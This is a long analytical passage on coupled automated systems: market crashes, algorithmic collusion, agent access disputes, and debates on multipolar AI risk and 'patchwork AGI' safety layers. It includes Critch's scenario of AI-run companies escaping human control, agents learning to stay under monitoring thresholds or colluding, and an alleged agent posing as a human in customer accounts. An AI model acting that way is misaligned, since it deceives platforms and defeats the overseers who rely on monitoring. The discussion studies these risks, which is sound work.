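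Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion" because platforms and sellers are at different levels of the market. Unlike ordinary tacit collusion, it does not require anyone to threaten retaliation. The platform and the sellers still depend on each other because each side's choices affect what is profitable for the other.

The size of the harm depends heavily on the formula. A product gets 1.30 points for being ranked first, but the best and worst products differ by only about 0.05 points for quality and price together. Without the extra points, the agent would choose almost at random, and consumer surplus would be about 0.14, lower than in any row of the table. The platform's honest ranking therefore leads shoppers to good products, so they suffer when the platform abandons it.

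The simulated platform also earns money only from bids and never loses a dissatisfied customer, so it has no reason to rank by quality. Affonso did base the agent's preference for high-ranked products on benchmark results, so the direction of the effect is plausible. But an agent that paid more attention to quality would be harder to exploit. When Affonso tripled the agent's weight on quality, the extra harm from both sides learning fell from 19.7 percentage points to 10.6. Human checks also helped, but shoppers still lost 15% when they overrode half of the agent's choices.

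### Disputes over access

A platform has even more power over shopping agents if it can keep them out. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser secretly entered customers' Amazon accounts while posing as a human shopper. Perplexity replied that an agent should have the same rights as the user it works for. Amazon has reasonable grounds to worry about security, but it also wants customers to use its own shopping assistant, Rufus, instead of a competitor's.

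European regulators are dealing with similar disputes. According to Macfarlanes, the Commission is investigating Meta for restricting other companies' chatbots on WhatsApp, and Google for training its models on YouTube data while preventing rival developers from doing so.

In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 features of its Android phone software to competing AI services. Users will be able to start a rival assistant with a spoken command and have it book a taxi in another app. The changes are due from July 2027, but Google has appealed this order too. If the order takes effect, assistants will compete on more equal terms. But they will all depend on the same Android features, and a faulty update could disable them all at once.

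## Market crashes and other failures of interacting automated systems

Trading programs were reacting to one another long before companies had AI agents, and exchanges record the time of every trade. Market crashes are therefore among the best documented failures of coupled systems.

### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Most of this timeline comes from their summary, as reprinted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Times are Eastern. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

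| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:30 | Offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion, amid worries about European debt |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund's program began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency trading firms, which had built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, sold about 2,000. The price fell 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, passing many back and forth, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy fell to $58 million, and the price dropped another 1.7% |
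| 2:45:28 | The exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and the price soon began to rise |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stopped selling |
| 3:08 | The E-mini was nearly back to its price before the drop |

The fund's program had only one target, which was to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of at least this size, the fund had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

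The rule created a feedback loop through trading volume. When high-frequency firms passed contracts back and forth, volume rose even though hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts, and the program responded by selling faster. If each contract it sold changed hands *m* times in the next minute, the program would sell another 0.09*m* contracts. Each contract sold would therefore lead to more than one further sale if contracts changed hands more than 11 times.

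The regulators' figures suggest that this loop was weaker than the rule implies. High-frequency firms traded nearly 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, about a third of the total, so the program's 9% target would have been about 38,000 contracts for those minutes. The program sold only about 35,000 between 2:32 and 2:45, so it probably fell behind.

A second feedback loop arose because trading firms limited how many contracts they would hold. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses confidential records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade. Among more than 15,000 accounts, it classifies 16 as high-frequency traders. These accounts took part in about a third of normal trading but never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Slower market makers, which also buy and resell during the day, never held more than 1,500 between them. Meanwhile, long-term investors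 were selling 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors were buying. The trading firms could buy only a fraction of the excess, and when they reached their limits, they started selling too.

Arbitrageurs took most of the rest. They bought cheap E-minis and sold the corresponding shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.

Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the high-frequency accounts adjusted their holdings to price changes the same way they had on the three previous days. The programs made the crash worse without malfunctioning, by following their usual pattern in a market that had lost most of its buyers.

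### When buyers' programs switched off

The pause ended the fall in the E-mini, but a second crisis was beginning in individual shares. Many firms had set their trading programs to stop automatically after large price moves. Their staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would cancel some of the trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms returned to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares, and others withdrew from the market completely.

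Sell orders kept arriving, and when some shares had no serious buyers left, the orders matched placeholder quotes that market makers had never expected anyone to accept, some as low as a penny. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, and the exchanges cancelled those trades.

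### The dispute over causes

The regulators blamed the size and speed of the fund's sale at a time when traders were already nervous. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* objects that such firms may make dozens or even hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble. That objection depends on what counts as similar, because the regulators found only two single-day E-mini sales as large in the previous twelve months.

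The recovery is better evidence that the sale wasn't enough by itself to cause the crash. The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the remaining 40,000 or so in the six minutes after it. Prices rose in those six minutes, even though the program was selling more than twice as fast, because other traders were willing to buy again.

In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, or placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted running a program that day that kept large sell orders just far enough from the market price to avoid trading. It modified them more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. The orders made up 20–29% of all the sell orders in the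 market, and he cancelled them at 2:40, a minute before the steepest part of the fall began.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, considered it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash. They analysed all the orders in the market, not just completed trades, and found that orders so far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. They thought the regulators' original explanation fitted the data. Sarao's admission doesn't settle the question, because he made it in a consent order and couldn't have known how other firms' programs had reacted to him. Aldrich and colleagues conceded that a program looking for such distant orders might have reacted to them, and outsiders can't inspect the programs that were running.

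Another explanation is that the links between markets failed. *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, describes research by Bart Yueshen and Albert Menkveld which found that arbitrage between trading venues broke down just before the crash. The shares whose prices first drifted apart across venues were also the first to crash. Without arbitrageurs, the fund could sell only to buyers in its own market, and Yueshen and Menkveld estimate that this cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. Coupling between markets therefore spread the selling on 6 May, but while it lasted it also gave sellers access to more buyers.

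In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. These traders often took the last few contracts available at a price just before it moved, so slower traders got a worse price. The explanations are compatible, because the crash may have required a large sale, thin demand and fast resale together.

### August 2007: funds with similar holdings

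Three years earlier, investment funds had harmed one another without trading directly. From 6 to 9 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds that pick shares with statistical models reported record losses. These funds bought shares that their models rated highly and bet against others, so that a general rise or fall in the market would hardly affect them.

In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) proposed that one or more large funds had to close their positions quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded more collateral. Closing positions meant selling the shares they held and buying back those they had sold short, which moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Some of those funds then had to close positions as well.

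The loop gain depends on the funds' combined size. Suppose similar funds hold positions worth $20 billion in total, and each fund keeps its positions at eight times its capital. One fund then closes $1 billion of positions, which moves prices against the group by 0.5%.

1. The funds lose 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million.
2. To get back to eight times their reduced capital, they must close another $800 million of positions.
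3. This moves prices again, and the next round of sales is $640 million.

The loop gain is 0.8, so total sales approach 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times the original amount, or $5 billion. If the funds held $30 billion instead, the gain would be 1.2 and each round of sales would be larger than the last. No manager could calculate the gain from one fund's records, because it depends on the other funds' holdings too.

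Khandani and Lo (2011) later used transactions data to date the selling more precisely. Their simulations suggest a short burst of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until 1 p.m. They think that firms that normally buy and resell shares during the day began withdrawing capital on 8 August, which would have made each later sale move prices further.

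The funds' strategies rebounded on 10 August. This supports the forced-selling explanation, since bad news about the companies would probably have affected their share prices for longer. But Khandani and Lo inferred the chain of events from reported returns and simulated portfolios. They couldn't see the funds' trades or identify the first seller.

At first, the funds were only an example of algorithmic monoculture, because their managers had studied similar data and found similar patterns. They became coupled when one fund's sales changed the prices that the other funds' capital depended on.

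### October 2025: forced selling in crypto markets

On 10 October 2025, crypto exchanges closed billions of dollars of customers' positions after sudden news about tariffs. Most of these positions were perpetual futures, contracts without an end date that let traders bet on a coin's price with a small deposit. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who deposits $1,000 and takes a position worth $10,000. A 10% fall in the price would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange sells the position after a 9% fall. If it can't find a buyer until the price has fallen 12%, the trader has lost $1,200, and somebody else has to cover the $200 that the deposit doesn't.

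Exchanges keep insurance funds for such losses. If the money runs out, they close the positions of traders who have made a profit, which is called auto-deleveraging. Most exchanges start with the traders whose profit multiplied by leverage is highest, a formula that the exchange BitMEX had introduced by 2016. On 10 October, the exchange Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes.

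Forced selling can feed on itself, because each sale lowers the price and may push other traders past their limits. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, measured this loop's gain, λ, on Hyperliquid, which publishes every forced sale:

*λ = (fall in price per dollar sold) × (dollars of new forced sales per unit fall in price)*.

For example, if $10 million of forced sales lowers the price by 0.1%, and a fall of 0.1% triggers another $1.5 million of forced sales, λ is 0.15. Forced sales then total $10 million/(1 − 0.15), or about $11.8 million.

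The feedback loop's measured gain stayed at about 0.1 to 0.2 throughout the crash, so the loop added only 11–25% to the sales that the original shock would have forced anyway. This differs sharply from the account in FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025*, which calls the event a "margin-driven liquidation spiral". Garcia Seuma attributes the severity to the size of the shock, the number of positions exposed to it and the disappearance of buyers.

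Hyperliquid's rules helped keep the gain low. Its backstop took over 63% of the forced sales without putting them on the open market, so they didn't lower the price further. Auto-deleveraging may have caused sales elsewhere, though. Some traders use a futures position to protect coins they hold on another exchange. If Hyperliquid closes the futures position, the coins are unprotected and the trader has a reason to sell them.

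The main limit of the measurement is that it covers only the loop within a single exchange. A forced sale on Hyperliquid can lower prices on Binance and trigger sales there, which then lower prices on Hyperliquid. FTI Consulting describes another link. Traders use one pool of collateral for several coins, so a fall in one coin can force the sale of another. The gain for all coins and exchanges together could be considerably higher than 0.2.

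Researchers can't easily check this because other exchanges publish less data. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), a companion study, reports that Binance no longer provides records of individual forced sales. The total is also uncertain. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds* reports about $19.3 billion in losses and at least 1.6 million closed accounts, while Amberdata's *How 3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* counts $9.89 billion in forced closures, 70% of them within 40 minutes.

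Analysts also disagree about whether the crash was predictable. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) calls it a predictable result of a shortage of buy and sell orders that anyone could in principle have observed beforehand. Garcia Seuma compared seven large crypto crashes and found no single market measure that indicated in advance how severe they would be. A shortage of orders can make a market vulnerable without indicating when a shock will come or how large it will be.

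### Bots bidding to go first

Crypto trading has also produced bidding wars between programs. On Ethereum, a public network for payments and contracts, users attached a fee to each transaction, and those who paid more usually went first. If a coin was cheaper on one exchange than on another, only the first program to trade could collect the difference. In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Philip Daian and colleagues (2019) recorded programs monitoring one another's pending bids and repeatedly raising their own. They called these contests priority gas auctions because Ethereum's fees are based on units of work called gas.

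Suppose the opportunity is worth $100, the first bid is $1, and each program outbids the other by 10%. The loop gain is 1.1, and the bids pass $100 on the 49th raise. A similar rule drove up the price of the fly book, but this loop had two limits. A bid above $100 would lose money, and the contest ended whenever the network confirmed a new batch of transactions, about every 15 seconds.

The contests hurt other users by raising fees and filling space in each batch with failed attempts. Daian and colleagues also warned that large enough profits could tempt the operators who ordered transactions to rewrite recent ones, which would endanger the whole network. From 2021, many programs moved to private channels where rivals couldn't see their bids. They still competed for the same profits, but the move broke this loop because they could no longer respond to each other's bids.

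### Wikipedia's bots

Bots that edit Wikipedia are a much slower example from outside finance. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova and colleagues, 2017) examined 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. On the English edition, each bot undid other bots' edits an average of 105 times over the decade, while each person undid other people's edits an average of three times. The researchers interpreted the exchanges between bots as conflicts, some of which lasted years.

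R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker disputed this later in 2017. They examined the bots' edits and found that most reversals were routine maintenance. Suppose an old page title redirects readers to an article called "Car". An editor renames the article "Automobile", and a bot updates the redirect. If another editor later restores the name "Car", a second bot changes the redirect back. The second bot has undone the first one's edit, but both have worked correctly.

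This objection applies to claims about coupling as well as to the word "conflict". In the redirect example, both bots respond to people's decisions and would stop if editors stopped renaming the article. Counting reversals can't distinguish this from a loop in which each bot's edit causes the other's. Geiger and Halfaker found some genuine disputes between bots, but these were a small share of the total. Bot operators could fix their rules, and Wikipedia's administrators could block a bot that kept making unwanted changes.

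### Fixed rules and learned behaviour

The table compares the five cases using the channels defined at the start.

| Case | Channel | Speed | Loop | What broke or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Competition | Seconds to minutes | Sales lowered prices and raised volume, which led to more sales | A pause by the exchange |
| August 2007 | Competition | Hours to days | One fund's sales caused losses that forced others to sell | Probably the end of the forced selling |
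| Crypto, October 2025 | Competition and dependence on exchanges | Minutes | Forced sales lowered prices and triggered more forced sales | The exchange's backstop |
| Transaction bidding | Competition | Seconds | Each bid prompted a higher one | The value of the prize and the next batch of transactions |
| Wikipedia bots | Data | Often weeks or longer | Bots changed one another's edits | Operators and administrators |

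Most of the programs whose rules are known didn't learn while they ran. The mutual fund's program kept its trades to 9% of market volume, crypto exchanges publish the formulas they use to close positions, and the Wikipedia bots followed instructions that people had written. The funds of 2007 had fitted their models to past data, but they did the damage by reducing positions after a loss, which a simple risk limit or a worried manager can trigger. High-frequency firms keep their programs secret, and some of those programs may have adapted during the day, although Kirilenko and colleagues found no change in the group's trading pattern.

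These cases show that tight coupling can be dangerous even without machine learning. They provide little evidence about learned behaviour, such as simulated traders learning to coordinate without communicating.

### How circuit breakers cut a loop

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops or limits trading after a large price move. The one that paused the E-mini in 2010 acts before the move happens. If filling the waiting orders would move the price by more than six index points, or about 0.6% at the time, the exchange stops matching buyers with sellers. During the pause, traders can still place, change or cancel orders. The exchange then reopens with an auction that sets a single price for all the orders.

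While trading is paused, programs have no new prices to react to, so the feedback loop stops. It starts again when trading resumes, so the pause helps only if something changes in the meantime, usually because buyers have had time to arrive. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if important news broke.

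The pause may not have caused the recovery on its own. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a fund tracking the S&P 500 were arriving later and later during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label those trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could now tell old prices from new ones. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the pause and the labeling happened so close together that both may have helped.

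Pauses can also make selling worse. When firms' own programs stopped in May 2010, each firm protected itself but left fewer buyers in a market that stayed open. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* lists among the official lessons that one firm's withdrawal may do little harm, but many at once can cause a crisis. An exchange-wide pause avoids the problem by stopping sellers and buyers together. Regulators soon added a five-minute pause across all US exchanges for any major share whose price moved 10% within five minutes.

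An exchange-wide circuit breaker can itself prompt selling, because investors who expect the market to close may sell early to avoid being unable to sell later, which pushes prices closer to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. China's stock market seemed to show it in January 2016, under a new rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. On 7 January, the rule's fourth trading day, the market fell 5% soon after opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% within about two minutes. Regulators suspended the rule the next day. Prices might have fallen anyway, but the two limits were close together, so investors had a strong reason to sell quickly.

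### Regulators on AI and correlated trading

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned, in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, that firms relying on similar models or data could take increasingly similar positions and then act alike in a crisis. This would repeat the conditions of August 2007, but firms would hold similar positions because they shared a model or supplier. The committee also warned that trading models might learn to make market stress more likely because it is profitable.

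In 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed correlated trading among the main risks of AI, along with dependence on a few suppliers, cyber attacks and poorly understood models. Its October 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, examined how authorities could measure these risks. The FSB found that most authorities were still at an early stage of this work and lacked good data on which firms use AI and for what.

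These warnings describe how a crisis could develop, but they are not evidence that AI has caused one. The concern about correlated positions has a historical precedent, while the concern about models learning to profit from market stress rests on reasoning about incentives. The latter would be hard to confirm from market data, because panic selling looks much the same whether or not a program learned to encourage it.

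### Why incidents can't give a failure rate

Incident reports leave out the interactions that ended safely, and the Flash Crash shows how much a failure rate depends on the number of these. Three E-mini sales in about a year were at least as large as the fund's, and one of them preceded a crash, a rate of one in three. Including every sale that might fit Nautilus's idea of a similar one could lower the rate to less than one in a hundred. Neither rate would help much in predicting the outcome of the next large sale, which might use a different program on a calmer day.

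Comparing crashes with similar situations that ended safely is more informative than studying crashes alone. Garcia Seuma matched each of the seven crypto crashes with price falls of similar depth that hadn't led to a wave of forced selling. If a rising loop gain gave warning of a crash, the gain should have been higher before the crashes than before the harmless falls. It was above the typical level for the harmless falls in only four of the seven cases, which could easily be chance. Without the harmless falls for comparison, a researcher might have mistaken the rise for a warning sign.

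Darius and colleagues look for risks by constructing scenarios, such as one in which AI agents trading electricity on a smart grid all follow the same signals. This method can reveal failures that haven't happened yet, but it can't show how likely they are.

Estimating a rate would require complete records from ordinary days, which few outsiders can get. Kirilenko and colleagues had such records for the E-mini market, but after they published their first results, the CFTC ended academic access to the data.

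## Whether coupled AI systems should be treated as one system

After the Flash Crash, US regulators introduced trading pauses that apply regardless of which firm's program is selling. Writers on advanced AI disagree about how far to take this approach. Some expect groups of separately built systems to develop abilities or cause disasters that nobody could trace to any single system. Others would keep judging each system and each company separately.

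### Hanson and Yudkowsky on sharing between AI projects

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of a research institute on advanced AI, debated an early version of this question in 2008. Yudkowsky expected one AI project to improve itself until it had surpassed all the others. Hanson expected many projects to trade and share improvements, so that the whole economy would grow faster.

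Hanson (2008), in *Test Near, Apply Far*, argued that people should apply an idea to the distant future only if it has already worked on familiar cases. He therefore looked at how technologies usually develop, starting out in many incompatible designs and then converging on a few standards. Anyone who keeps an unusual design misses out on other people's improvements. He also thought that an intelligent machine would need an enormous amount of knowledge, more than a small team could build from scratch.

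In a live 2011 debate, Hanson added a historical argument. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely because the groups had few ways to share knowledge. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over land, and half from neighbours who copied them or had children with them. The Industrial Revolution gave Edinburgh a head start but not control of the world, because Edinburgh needed trading partners and other places could copy it. Hanson still thought Yudkowsky's scenario had a small chance of happening and was worth guarding against.

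Yudkowsky set out his case in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*. It had four main premises:

- Human skills draw on general abilities. An AI that could do biology research as well as a person could also learn many other jobs, so he didn't expect a large population of narrow specialists.
- AI systems can't easily exchange what they have learned. Even two copies of one program that see the same apple may store the idea in incompatible forms.
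- Improvements to one system's code are hard to transfer to a system with a different design. Systems clever enough to do it could also improve themselves, and he expected one to have pulled ahead by then.
- Self-improvement can feed on itself, like a nuclear chain reaction.

The last premise is about loop gain, which physicists call *k* in a chain reaction. Yudkowsky pointed out that a gain of only 1.0006 can double a reactor's output in a tenth of a second. Doubling takes about 1,155 rounds at that gain, so each round lasts less than a ten-thousandth of a second. If an AI's improvements came that fast, nobody would have time to react to them or copy them.

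An invented example shows how much depends on the speed of copying. Suppose a leading project doubles its ability every year, while a follower's own work adds 50%. Without copying, the follower drops to 6% of the leader's level after ten years. If it also closes a fifth of the remaining gap each year by copying, its share *r* of the leader's ability changes each year to

*0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75r*,

which settles at one half. The leader stays ahead but never escapes. If the leader doubled its ability every week and copying went no faster than before, the follower would end up below 1%.

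### How their premises have held up

Hanson was right that designs would converge. Most leading language models use the same basic architecture, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help almost everyone who uses it. Knowledge has also moved between projects more easily than Yudkowsky expected. Developers train models on the answers of rival models, and one American laboratory used a Chinese model to write early training data for its own model.

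A weaker version of Yudkowsky's point about incompatible representations still holds. Developers can sometimes combine two models by averaging their weights, but this works best when both started from the same model. Preferences hidden in lists of numbers that one model generates also pass to another model far more strongly when the two have a common origin. Systems with different origins can still learn from each other because they all read and write human language. Much of the knowledge sharing that Yudkowsky thought would require a special language has happened through ordinary text.

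He was closer to right about specialists. The most capable models are general, and developers often make a specialist by giving a general model extra training, tools or instructions. Hanson was right that AI would need vast amounts of human knowledge, but he called it "pure fantasy" to expect intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. He had hopes for Cyc, a database of facts that people entered by hand. Modern language models acquired most of their knowledge by training on raw text.

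None of this settles who was right about the outcome, because both men were describing a stage at which AI does much of the work of improving AI. The barriers to sharing also now come more from secrecy and less from incompatible designs. For example, Anthropic hid Claude's full reasoning to hinder distillation. Researchers could follow the dispute by measuring how long rivals take to match each advance by a leading laboratory. If that time kept growing as AI took over more of the research, it would support Yudkowsky's view.

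### A process that doesn't depend on any one firm

Competition between many AI projects could end badly even if none pulls ahead. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to continue regardless of who carries out each step. For example, if one person wanders off from a group walking to a restaurant, the others keep going, and it doesn't much matter who leads.

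His main story is about a "production web" of automated companies:

1. Companies adopt AI tools that take over management, because those that don't fall behind.
2. Mostly automated companies trade with one another and cut out slow human steps, such as payments through ordinary banks.
3. Goods become so cheap that nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered.
4. People realise that the companies no longer serve them, but by then they depend on them too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up resources that humans need to survive.

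In one variant, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to avoid being bypassed, and countries with strict rules relax them to avoid losing business. All the variants end the same way, so Critch concludes that fixing or shutting down one company's AI wouldn't be enough to prevent that outcome. He recommends making individual systems safer and reducing the competitive pressure on all of them.

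Many coupled systems don't meet Critch's description. The fly book's price would have stopped rising if either bookseller had switched off its program, and margins at German petrol stations rose only where every local station had adopted pricing software. The shared hiring algorithm fits better, because one firm's refusal to use it would achieve little. A firm that went back to its own recruiter would only hurt its own chances, and its rival would still prefer the algorithm.

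Competition alone also doesn't explain the production web. It explains why companies automate, but not why their software stops serving the companies' owners, who need food and air like everyone else. In the story, nobody fully understands the software's objectives, because training produced them. Software that faithfully served the owners would presumably warn them and help them press governments for common rules.

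Critch's argument is strongest if serving people puts a company at such a disadvantage that its rivals displace it. Spending money on people might not have that effect. A company that reinvests all its gains and grows 10% a year would be only about 10% larger after fifty years than one that gave up 2% of those gains to benefit people. Waiting for human approval could be a much greater disadvantage. If a manager takes a day to approve a deal that programs can negotiate in a minute, a company that skips approval could make over a thousand deals in that time. Researchers could measure the effect of waiting for approval by comparing firms that keep people in charge of such decisions with similar firms that don't.

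### General ability in a group of agents

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) present a "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, under which that range of ability first appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

To produce a financial report, for example, one agent might find company filings, a second extract the figures and a third run the calculations, while a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow because cheap specialist agents are often good enough, and because common standards make it easier for agents to find and use each other. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will take longer to appear. A better program for assigning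 tasks could make the whole network more capable very quickly.

Their description of individual models is already dated. They wrote that most models couldn't complete software tasks that would take a person three hours, but the best models now often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more. The more one model can do by itself, the less likely a group is to reach general ability first. Groups may still matter afterwards, since many capable agents working together could do things that one can't.

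Testing one model couldn't reveal a patchwork AGI, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that, across many kinds of work, routinely solve problems none of their members can solve. Cooperation doesn't guarantee that a group will outperform its members. In the *Worse Together* experiments, teams of agents did worse than a single agent, although those teams used copies of one model and so had no complementary skills to combine.

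They propose four layers of protection and acknowledge difficulties with them.

| Layer | Examples | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Market rules | Agents trade in a closed environment with monitored exits, and trading pauses if activity surges | Every exit that makes the market useful could also let harm out |
| Safety of each agent | Agents must resist manipulation and accept being shut down before they can join | Safety checks cost time and money, so careful agents may lose business |
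| Monitoring | Overseers look for groups of agents that keep working together and suddenly become more capable | Agents may learn to stay just below a known threshold |
| Law and regulation | Riskier agents pay more for insurance, and authorities limit how much power a group can gather | Someone could capture the central bodies that enforce the rules |

Under the market rules, an agent that filled a shared database with duplicate information would pay a higher fee, because duplicates make searches slower and less accurate for everyone. An agent would also deposit a bond before taking on a high-stakes task, and would lose it if an independent overseer found malice or negligence.

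The four layers protect best if they fail independently. If each then misses one dangerous event in ten, all four together miss one in 10,000. But if they rely on the same AI model, algorithmic monoculture would weaken the safeguards as well as the agents. If that model fails to recognize 1% of dangerous events, all four layers miss those events, and the combined failure rate is at least one in 100.

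Permanent identities and public reputations could also help agents collude. Sellers can keep prices high by punishing price-cutters only if they can identify them. Petrol sellers have used a shared information platform to coordinate. Tomašev and colleagues propose software to detect collusion, but it would have to detect agreements that their own rules had made easier to keep.

### Good outcomes as a joint property

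Trivedi and colleagues don't assume that a group of systems has an intelligence or goal of its own. In their view, a system can do exactly what its owner wants and still make everyone worse off, because the result depends on how others adapt to it. This can happen, for example, through the self-undermining property or when a new system moves everyone from a good equilibrium to a worse one.

They measure the second danger as

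*equilibrium selection risk = W(old equilibrium) − W(new equilibrium)*,

where *W* is a measure of everyone's welfare. In the two-seller market used earlier, two fixed prices of 0.667 are an equilibrium, and so are two programs that each charge 0.40 plus half of the rival's price, which settle at 0.80. If both sellers switch to these programs, their combined profits rise from 0.889 to 0.960, but buyers' surplus falls from 0.889 to 0.720. Total welfare drops from 1.778 to 1.680, so the risk is about 0.10. The answer depends on who counts, since a measure that left out buyers would record the switch as an improvement.

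Before releasing a system, a developer could try to predict how everyone will respond to it. Trivedi and colleagues think this won't be enough, partly because people also respond to the predictions. They also argue that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, however accurate the predictions are.

They also reply to the view that competition will reward cooperative systems without any special effort. They say competition does this when the same parties meet repeatedly, recognise each other, and can punish bad behaviour before it does much damage, but AI systems often deal with strangers or through intermediaries. This reply is fair, but the same conditions also help sellers cooperate against their customers, so whether cooperation is good depends on who is left out of it.

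### The case for judging each firm separately

One argument against treating coupled AI systems as one system is that firms depended on one another long before they had AI. A café that raises its prices affects the café next door, but people still regard them as two businesses. Economists can study how the cafés affect each other while inspectors check each kitchen separately. On this view, software makes some reactions faster but does not create a new kind of entity that needs its own rules.

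Competition between programs also disciplines firms, as when sellers' repricing programs on Amazon undercut one another. A firm whose AI performs badly can lose customers to rivals, provided customers notice and the rivals don't use the same AI. More broadly, *The Polarity Problem* suggests that humanity would tend to be safer with several powerful, independent AI systems than with one dominant system. If everyone treated coupled systems as a single system under one manager, they could weaken the independence that provides this safety.

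Responsibility is also clearer when it stays with each firm. Suppose ten companies equally share a $10 million penalty for harm that one of them could have prevented for $2 million. Prevention would save that company only its $1 million share, so it has no financial reason to act. It would have one if it had to pay the whole penalty. Joint responsibility also gives every firm an excuse to blame the market.

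Tomašev and colleagues answer that the law already holds some groups responsible. When employees together cause harm, a court can make their company pay. But a company has assets, managers and a legal identity, while the petrol stations in a German town share none of these. Courts would need to identify something similar in a network of agents before holding the network liable.

Individual responsibility works less well when every firm has behaved reasonably. In the Flash Crash, high-frequency traders followed their usual patterns, and penalising one of them would have done little to prevent another crash. The exchange's pause affected the whole market without making every firm in it liable. A shared marketplace can therefore have common rules while each firm remains separately responsible, but someone needs authority over the marketplace.

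### How strong the links are

Much of the disagreement is about how strong the coupling is, which researchers can often measure. An analyst who ignores the feedback misses only a small part of any change when the loop gain is one sixteenth, as between two best-response pricing programs, but most of it when the gain is 0.8, as in the example of funds with similar holdings.

However, several weak links can add up. In the earlier retraining example, nine learners never settled, although each influenced the others only slightly. So the whole system may be unstable even if most links are weak. To check, researchers would need to measure the feedback loop across all the firms, including links between markets, which is hard when companies and exchanges keep their records private.

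### Whether the whole has aims

A group can behave predictably without having goals. Critch advises against treating the processes he describes as agents, even though competition can keep pushing an economy in one direction. Tomašev and colleagues allow that some groups of agents could have beliefs and goals different from their members', as some philosophers think companies do. But they also describe markets in which order arises from prices alone.

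A group can reach the same result by another route when someone blocks the first, even if its members share no aim. Petrol margins rose under Germany's noon rule, for example, but each station had its own reason to start with a high price. A stronger sign of a shared aim would be members repeatedly giving up their own interests for a goal that none of them had alone, without payment or threats to explain it. Researchers could look for this in experiments with language model agents. Even if they didn't find it, a group could still be dangerous, because price spirals and market crashes don't require a shared aim.

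### Whether testing single systems is enough

A test of one program can miss what happens when others respond. The next table shows what the rule "0.40 plus half of the rival's price" would do in three tests.

| Rival used in the test | Program's price | Rival's price |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed price of 0.667 | 0.733 | 0.667 |
| A program that always plays its best response | 0.743 | 0.686 |
| A copy of the same program | 0.800 | 0.800 |

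When tested against the fixed price, the program earns only 1% less than it could, so it looks like a harmless seller that charges slightly too much. Only the test against a copy of itself reveals a market price 20% above the competitive level. An inspector with the code could have worked this out, but few rules that programs learn in training are this simple.

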